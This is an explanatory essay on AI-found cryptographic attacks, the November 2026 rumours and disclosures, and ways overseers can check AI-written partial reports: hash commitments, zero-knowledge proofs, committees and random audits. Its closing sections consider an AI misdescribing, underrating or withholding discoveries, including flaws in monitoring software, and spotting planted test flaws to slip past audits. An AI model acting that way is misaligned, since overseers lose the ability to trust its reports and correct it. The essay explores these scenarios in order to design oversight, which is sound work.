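On November 16 Anthropic privately shared new results about lattices with several outside cryptographers, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Rumours spread over the next two weeks. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees, researchers who claimed to have seen the findings, and alarmed talk among cryptographers.

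On November 25, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on his widely read blog that he was "virtually certain" the AI labs were keeping secret one or more "bombshells" that could help to break codes (Aaronson 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). He had heard this from several reliable sources, but he warned that he was much less sure what the bombshells were, and that people might have garbled the details.

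Two days later, Aaronson (2026) tried to be more precise in *Every call*, using an imaginary telephone call with a financial journalist. He said he had specific information about a coming theoretical breakthrough that would not endanger any system in use. He had also heard endless rumours of more dangerous results, which he took seriously but couldn't confirm.

Many people missed the distinction. Elon Musk and others amplified the story, which turned into a claim that AI had found a fast way to factor large numbers, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). Such a method would break RSA, an encryption method that protects much of the internet and relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. The claim sounded plausible because AI had just solved several famous mathematical problems. In September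 an Anthropic engineer had also used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number, though by organising a lot of computing power rather than discovering a new method.

On November 28 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told its customers that it had seen no specific evidence of an immediate practical threat. By the next day 21 cryptographers had set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess new attacks and advise on disclosing them. Steve Weis, who announced the group, worked at Anthropic and had written its HAWK paper with one co-author. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that Weis had to explain that the group was independent and that his post was not a hint. The group's website already listed a "forthcoming" statement.

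Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur whom Anthropic had briefed, then posted a hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts how Michael DeBono recovered the title by having Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Fable guess plausible titles and finding one that matched the hash.

Anyone can test guesses against a hash, even though nobody can run it backwards. If ten phrases in a title each had eight plausible wordings, there would be about a billion possible titles, and an ordinary computer could try them all within minutes. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random number to the title before computing the hash.

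Anthropic released four papers on November 30. Before then, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi had said publicly that he had seen a "very significant" result and that it didn't concern RSA, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

### What the four papers contained

One paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's new standards. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both are efficient because they use lattices with a regular algebraic structure. HAWK is still a proposal, but Martin reported that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare, usually alongside an older method.

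The advance is that the number of steps the attack needs grows more slowly as the lattice gets larger. As a simplified comparison, suppose that for a lattice of size *n*, an older attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes *n* to the power log₂ *n*. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the older attack's step count from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², but the new one's only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

The real attack, which the Cryptography Incident Review Group called "galactic", has such large overheads that it is useless at the sizes people use. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Known attacks would need vastly fewer and are already impractical. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and add more components to become stronger, so the slower growth in operations doesn't directly make them easier to attack.

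The group expected researchers to improve the attack but didn't know whether the improvements would ever threaten real systems. Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT, one of its members, said that the work didn't threaten today's encryption, and a US government source called it theoretical, according to Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'*. Aaronson also saw no imminent danger, but he thought that the structured problems behind the standards could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. He had wondered for years why NIST hadn't accepted larger keys in exchange for less structure.

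The other three papers supported the security of lattice-based encryption, and Anthropic had found no better way to attack the main lattice systems with ordinary computers. People who had heard only the rumours did not know this.

### Can anyone hide that a secret exists?

Anthropic's channel seems to have kept the method secret for two weeks. Aaronson, who had good sources, still didn't know on November 30 how the algorithm worked. But the channel could not keep the algorithm's existence secret.

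Hints are much easier to let slip than a long mathematical proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 people know of a result and each has a 5% chance of dropping a hint within two weeks. The chance of at least one hint is 87%. If each has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking the details, the chance that anyone leaks them in those two weeks is less than 1%.

Silence can also be a clue. Suppose that an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is hiding an attack on RSA. A company with an attack to hide refuses to comment, while one without an attack denies the rumour 80% of the time. If the company says nothing, the observer should raise the estimate to

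0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36%

A company can avoid this by refusing to comment on any rumour, true or false, but then it can't correct the false ones. Individual experts have fewer options. Aaronson wrote that his offence was to have "refused to lie" when readers asked him directly, and a person who won't lie often reveals something by declining to answer.

Even if no one had leaked anything, a long silence about cryptography might have made specialists suspicious, just as the missing fission papers made Flyorov suspicious. OpenAI and Anthropic were rapidly publishing major results in other branches of mathematics, and Aaronson thought it would be astonishing luck if the new AI mathematicians left every cryptographic system unharmed.

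### Does it help to know that an attack exists?

The best evidence that knowing a discovery is possible helps others make it comes from Anthropic's work on AES. Claude gave up in the first runs because it believed nobody could improve on existing attacks on such a heavily studied cipher. A researcher told it that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then redesigned its search to look for new ideas, and found the main one after a few more such messages. In the HAWK project, one AI agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work.

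Giving up too early was clearly one of Claude's obstacles, and a credible report that an attack exists could encourage other searchers to keep going, as the researcher encouraged Claude. This case doesn't prove that it would, because the researcher didn't tell Claude that an attack existed, and Anthropic didn't compare the result with an identical run without encouragement.

A rumour can also make a search worth paying for. Suppose that an attacker would gain $1 million from breaking a cipher, that a search costs $100,000, as Anthropic's did, and that the attacker thinks it has a 5% chance of success. The expected gain is $50,000, less than the cost of the search, so the attacker doesn't bother. If a rumour raises the chance to 30%, the expected gain is $300,000 and the search looks worthwhile. But if the rumour leaves 20 possible targets, searching them all would cost $2 million, which still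 isn't worthwhile. The name of the target is therefore much more valuable to an attacker than the news that some attack exists.

In July Anthropic gave other researchers such a lead when it announced that Mythos could break a 13-round version of the LEA cipher in under an hour on a desktop computer. It held back the full results because it was still studying them. The announcement put nobody at risk because the real cipher has 24 rounds, but the same statement about a full cipher would have encouraged attackers to look for the break themselves.

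There is no public sign that the November rumours helped anyone find the lattice attack. Two weeks is a short time, and the most popular rumour wrongly pointed to RSA. Experts also already had reasons to study lattices. In August another researcher had published what he believed was a fast quantum algorithm for a related problem, and three others then showed that it didn't work.

The HAWK designers' private warning didn't stop others from looking for attacks either, because NIST's competition openly invites them. In late June four researchers published a different attack on HAWK that would have been much faster if their assumptions had held. In early July Saarinen, helped by AI, showed that one of the assumptions was probably false. One of the four, Cong Ling, later wrote that their group had also published work that might lead to a similar weakening of HAWK. Someone could plausibly have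 rediscovered the weakness even without rumours.

### What the rumours cost

Nobody has measured the total harm from the November rumours, but Aaronson suffered some of it. Hundreds of people abused him online. One demanded that his university fire him, and another responded to the discussion by asking a chatbot whether he was Jewish. Experts who see this may stay silent next time, even when they could correct a mistake.

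Companies may also act on the wrong information. Soghoian (2026) worries in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that panic will lead to a rushed replacement of encryption systems, which would cost more than a planned one and could knock important services offline. A rumour that the new standards are broken could instead persuade organisations to stop moving to them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group advised against stopping, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort than the new attack needs. Any delay would also expose more data to spies who collect encrypted messages now, hoping to read them later.

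### For and against consulting in private

Private consultation gave outside cryptographers two weeks to find out how serious the attack was. The review group used AI models to optimise it and estimate the resources it would need, and published their assessment on the same day as the papers. If Anthropic had published on November 16 without consulting them, journalists would have learned that AI had found an attack on the new encryption standards, and independent experts might have taken days to explain that nobody could run it. Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026) that Anthropic had also shared the results with the US government, which could then prepare its own advice.

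The argument against secrecy here is that it protected nobody, because no attacker could have used the result and there was no patch to wait for. Aaronson did not understand why Anthropic hadn't released the paper once the rumours began, since there was no imminent threat.

Anthropic could probably have kept most of the benefit by issuing a partial report when the rumours started. It could have said that the result required a quantum computer, was far from practical and had nothing to do with RSA, and that outside experts were checking it. Aaronson and Kobeissi each said part of this, but neither could speak for the company.

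Consulting independent experts also takes them out of the public debate. As Soghoian understands it, those who know about the undisclosed findings have promised secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. That would leave the people best able to calm a panic unable to comment. They also gain an advantage over everyone else, because cryptocurrencies depend on digital signatures and early news of a serious attack on a signature scheme could be worth a lot of money.

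Saarinen objects more broadly to relying on closed American models for this work. He compares the situation to the US government's attempts to control the spread of cryptography in the 1990s, and wants powerful open models for mathematics and cryptography. Such models would let outsiders check a company's claims without waiting for an invitation, but they would also help attackers.

### The discoveries that nobody has named

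The question Anthropic had left open in July became urgent on December 2, when the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat and didn't name the systems. Matishak and Martin noted that it was unclear whether the agencies meant the lattice papers, but that they referred to several companies and the NSA left its advice on the lattice standards unchanged. Soghoian treats the unnamed discoveries as separate from the published ones.

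On the same day, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several encryption methods, some of which also protect ordinary websites and cryptocurrencies. Filippo Valsorda inferred from the list that the hidden discovery might be a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves with an ordinary computer. These curves are another basis for signatures and key agreement.

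He may be wrong. The NSA hadn't approved any of those methods for such networks in the first place, so the list could be repeating old rules. The agency also didn't claim that anyone had broken them. Bruce Schneier then reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word more loosely than other people. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought everyone was reading too much into the announcements.

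According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA had responded by shutting down the labs' AI research on cryptography. The agency had also proposed that anyone who continues such work should need a security clearance and give the NSA a "first look" at the findings. These restrictions would reduce the number of people who could hint at a discovery. But the NSA also breaks codes, and many cryptographers don't trust it to prioritize fixing flaws. Soghoian thinks stopping the research is unwise and won't work.

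As with software flaws, the name of the affected system is sensitive, but defenders need it more than any other detail to decide which systems to replace first. If the name were withheld until they finished, it would have to stay secret for years. An executive order from June gives federal agencies until 2030 to move their most important systems to new methods of key agreement, and until 2031 for signatures. If others would find an attack once every two years on average (an invented figure), the chance that somebody has it by the end of 2030 is about 87%.

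NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring the older standards. If it gives one algorithm a much earlier date than the rest, readers will guess that the algorithm is weak. NIST could hide which one is weak by giving them all the same early date, but organisations would then have to replace their secure systems as urgently as the weak ones.

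## Can overseers judge a discovery they have not seen in full?

After the American agencies' announcement of December 2, most organisations had to decide how urgently to replace their encryption without knowing what the AI companies had found. Overseers who receive a partial report face much the same problem. Leaving out the usable detail limits proliferation, but overseers then have to trust the description, which may come from the AI that made the discovery. If the AI calls a dangerous flaw minor, whether by mistake or on purpose, its overseers will probably not examine the full discovery.

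### How well Claude rates its own findings

The best evidence on descriptions written by AI concerns severity ratings. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that security contractors had agreed with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 cases. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" and didn't know how often the model had mistakenly flagged code as vulnerable.

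Later samples look worse. In May, reviewers confirmed only 62% of the high and critical ratings they checked. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) describes 27 flaws in the public CVE catalogue that maintainers and independent scorers had also rated.

| Severity | Claude's rating | Rating after outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
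| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Claude overstated the severity of 13 of the 27 flaws and understated one. For example, it called a flaw in Temporal Server critical because an attacker could take control of other users' workflows. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Severity depends on how people set up a program and whom they trust to use it, and a model can't easily learn that from the source code.

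In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Claude's severity ratings with maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers have reasons to play down flaws in their own software, so the true gap may be smaller. Garrity suspects Claude was making a generic judgement without expert instructions. But Anthropic's public ledger leaves out the measurements behind each rating, as Garrity complained in June, so outsiders can't tell why Claude's ratings are higher.

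These errors don't look like concealment, since an AI that wanted to hide a flaw would rate it low. Overseers can also correct for a steady bias by expecting roughly four in ten high ratings to fall, at least until the developer changes the model. Ratings that are too low are a bigger problem for partial reports. Outside firms raised about 9% of Claude's medium and low ratings to high or critical, which they could do only because they had read the details.

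### Sealing the full report

Overseers who don't read a full report immediately can still make sure that nobody changes it undetected before they do. A hash commitment does this with a hash function, a public calculation that turns a document of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its fingerprint or to write a second document with the same fingerprint.

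1. The AI writes the full report, and the developer's software adds a long random number to it.
2. The software computes the fingerprint of the report and the number together.
3. The developer publishes the fingerprint, or gives it to a regulator, and keeps the report and the number in a restricted channel.
4. When someone is later allowed to read the report, they compute the fingerprint again and check that it matches.

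The random number is needed when outsiders could guess the contents, as they did with the title of Anthropic's lattice paper. A short notice giving only a project, a kind of bug and a severity grade would also be easy to guess. The developer has to keep the number safe, because nobody can check the fingerprint without it.

Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026, each with the fingerprint of one finding. The sealed document for a finding includes the project, the location of the flaw, a description, steps to reproduce it, and the severity ratings. It contains only a fingerprint of the exploit code, so Anthropic can publish the document without revealing the code and still prove later which code it had.

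Anthropic's list of the document's contents doesn't include a random number. The risk of an attacker guessing the document is probably small, because they would have to guess the exact wording of a long description. But Anthropic records unknown fields as empty, and a document with many empty fields would be easier to guess. Adding a random number would take almost no effort.

The public ledger reveals each finding in stages.

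| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic notifies the maintainer | The fingerprint and the date of the commitment |
| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| When the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, the project and the kind of bug, with the sealed document for anyone to check |

Severity comes out before the name of the project, which is the more sensitive of the two.

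A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has altered the document since the fingerprint became public, but not when Anthropic wrote it. The commitment dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or published the fingerprint. By September the ledger had received only two bulk updates, according to Garrity, so an outsider needs a dated copy of the ledger to prove a fingerprint's age.

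The fingerprint also can't show that the document is true, complete or correctly rated. A dishonest developer could seal several conflicting reports and later open only the one that turned out to be right. Anthropic's rule against removing fingerprints makes this harder, because the unopened ones stay on the list. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry or marks it as a duplicate before revealing the finding, the public sees only the fingerprint and date. Those two groups make up about 28% of the ledger. Most probably have an innocent explanation, since even editing a finding's details can create a new entry and withdraw the old one, but only someone with access to the documents could confirm that.

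Sealing is still useful for measuring an AI's judgement. The document preserves Claude's rating and the outside firm's rating as they stood when Anthropic computed the fingerprint. If the firm later revises its rating, the ledger shows both the original and the revision. Nobody can secretly change a rating to make it look more accurate before someone compares it with the facts.

### Proving a claim without revealing the secret

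A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. In a toy example from Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), a program adds two secret numbers. The proof shows that someone ran the program and got 5, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

In March 2026 Google used such a proof to report a more efficient quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin among other things. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, or about a twentieth of the earlier estimate. After some preparation, the machine could break a key in roughly nine minutes.

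The team thought publishing the method could help future attackers, and an ordinary embargo of a few months would end long before everyone had replaced the vulnerable systems. But people needed to know that the danger was closer than they had believed. An estimate without evidence would have been hard to trust and could have frightened cryptocurrency owners.

Google's secret was a circuit, a list of operations for a quantum computer. The circuit performs point addition, one step of the attack. Google wrote a checking program that took the secret circuit as input and published the circuit's fingerprint. The program generated 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's contents, so Google couldn't pick easy ones. It then simulated the circuit on every input, confirmed each answer, and checked that the circuit stayed within stated limits on size and number of operations. Special software ran the program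 and produced a short proof that it had finished without an error. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

If the circuit gave wrong answers for more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all the tests would be at most

(1 − 0.01)⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰

which is effectively zero. An error rate below 1% is good enough, because it would make the whole attack fail no more than 1% of the time.

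The proof covers only point addition, but readers can use it to work out how many operations the full attack needs. In the version that uses fewer qubits, each addition needs at most 2.7 million of the most resource-intensive operations, plus about 0.2 million for looking up values in a table. The attack performs 28 additions, or about 81 million operations, which is within the 90 million that Google claimed. The proof does not cover the estimates of nine minutes and 500,000 physical qubits, which depend on assumptions about future hardware.

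Within about two weeks, a Trail of Bits engineer forged a proof by exploiting bugs in Google's checking program. The forgery "proved" the existence of a circuit that beat Google's on every measure and apparently used none of the resource-intensive operations. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits concluded that these proofs shift trust from scientific experts to software and the cryptographers who design it. An AI that is good at finding software flaws might find one in the checker and use it to forge a proof.

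In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) urged other research teams to follow Google's example. Their colleague Craig Gidney, who had found the better method, soon decided against following that example. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) reports that the researcher André Schrottenloher published circuits that needed similar resources two months after Google's announcement. Schrottenloher had worked out the key ideas from the Google team's earlier papers.

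Gidney thinks that announcing a hidden solution draws more people to the problem, and that just knowing a solution exists can help them find one. Criminals can also learn from a proof whom to threaten for the secret. Gidney would now publish openly. This case shows that a sound proof can't protect a secret that people can rediscover. It doesn't show how much the announcement itself helped, because the earlier papers contained the main ideas.

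Few hazardous discoveries can be put in this form, because a program must be able to check whether the claim is true. That was possible for Google's circuits because they belong to a special class that ordinary computers can simulate, and the right answers are easy to calculate. Someone with a software exploit could prove that a secret input breaks a particular program, and researchers have demonstrated this with flaws that were already public. But proving every step of a large program's execution takes a lot of computation. The proof also wouldn't show how serious the flaw is, because that depends on facts about the program's users, as it did with Temporal Server.

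Biological discoveries suit this method least. No program can decide whether an altered virus would spread between people, and the experiments that would help answer the question could create the hazard. A proof could show that a prediction model gave a secret genetic sequence a high danger score, but the model might be wrong. The clearest exception is a flaw in DNA-screening software, since a program can check whether the software missed a sequence. Even then, the proof wouldn't show that the sequence produced a working toxin. A proof also has to state what it proves, and for some discoveries that statement would reveal the dangerous idea.

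### A committee that can read the whole report

For most hazardous discoveries, somebody has to read the full report. Navaie proposes a review committee for safety researchers who want to withhold part of their work, and an AI developer could adapt it. The committee includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company's own safety team can replace the outside expert if the necessary knowledge is proprietary, but the company still needs a named outside reviewer for claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. If people will use such a claim to justify releasing a system or making policy, the committee must be a standing body that keeps minutes.

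The members sign a form that records who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether measures such as redaction would reduce that harm. They also record how much they will disclose and when they will reconsider. The options for disclosure range from full publication, through redaction and controlled access, to delayed release. An incomplete form is itself a reason to reject the request for secrecy.

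A public log lists the level of disclosure, the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the committee members' names. People can appeal if they think the restriction is too broad, the committee isn't independent enough or the review date has passed. A new committee hears the appeal, and at least half its members must not have taken part in the first decision. Outsiders haven't seen the material, so they would probably find it easier to challenge a missed review date than the judgement that the material is dangerous.

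For an AI's discoveries, the developer would have to choose the members, and those members would need the original record as well as the AI's summary. At the invented leak rate of 0.5% per reader per year, three more readers would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to the risk of a leak.

Publishing the members' names makes them accountable, but it also gives thieves and spies a list of targets. Gidney's worry about threats applies to the members too. For the most dangerous discoveries, it may be better to give the names only to a regulator.

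Independent checks are not yet routine in AI safety research. In Navaie's pilot review of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample was small and only one person coded it, but the finding suggests developers would have to develop much of this practice themselves.

Committees are also slow. If three people each spent an hour on every one of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger, the review would take about 22,000 person-hours, or 11 years of full-time work for one person. A developer could use a committee for a rare discovery about a pathogen, but would need a faster method for thousands of software flaws. Navaie's wider proposal includes spot audits and independent checks chosen by lottery.

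### Opening reports at random

In an audit of partial reports, a vetted reviewer opens a random sample of the full reports and compares each with the description that other overseers received. If a share *p* of the descriptions are wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2% of partial reports misdescribe their contents, an overseer who opens 100 has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one that does. Google's 9,024 tests rely on the same calculation. The table gives the results for other error rates in a large collection of reports.

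| Share misdescribed | Chance that 100 reports include one | Reports to open for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 59 |
| 2% | 87% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

A clean audit is weaker evidence than it may seem. If 3% of the descriptions were wrong, an audit of 100 would still find no errors about 5% of the time. In a collection the size of Anthropic's ledger, 3% would be about 220 reports.

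The developer should seal every full report with a hash commitment before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise the AI or an employee could correct errors in the chosen reports before the auditor opens them. The auditor should choose the reports using random numbers that neither the AI nor its developer can predict.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong description. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 100 falls from 87% to 63%. An auditor who reads the files inside the restricted channel makes no new copies but still learns 100 secrets, so a larger sample makes a leak by that person more harmful.

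Auditors would also find many honest mistakes. If 9% of low and medium ratings are too low, as the outside firms' reviews suggest, auditors who opened 25 such reports would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one underrated flaw. One underrated flaw is therefore poor evidence of deception. A pattern would be more worrying, for example if the AI rated most flaws accurately but repeatedly played down those in its developer's monitoring software.

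An AI that misled its overseers only about a few valuable discoveries would be much harder to catch. If it had misdescribed five reports out of 7,349, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 7% chance of including any of them. The auditor should therefore take extra samples where a false description would be most useful to the AI, such as among low-rated flaws in systems that restrict what it can do.

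Anthropic's ledger covers only findings that the company has reported or plans to report. It leaves out roughly 30,000 candidates from the company's models. Computing a fingerprint takes almost no effort, so a developer could seal every candidate as soon as the model logs it, before anyone reviews it. An auditor could then sample those candidates too. The audit would still miss any flaw that the AI found but did not record.

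Overseers could look for such omissions by searching the AI's transcripts, or by planting known flaws in the code it examines and counting how many it reports. If the AI withheld a tenth of what it found, and it found 30 planted flaws, it would fail to report at least one of them about 96% of the time. The overseers would still have to work out whether it had hidden that flaw or missed it. An AI that could recognise the planted flaws might report all of them and withhold others.
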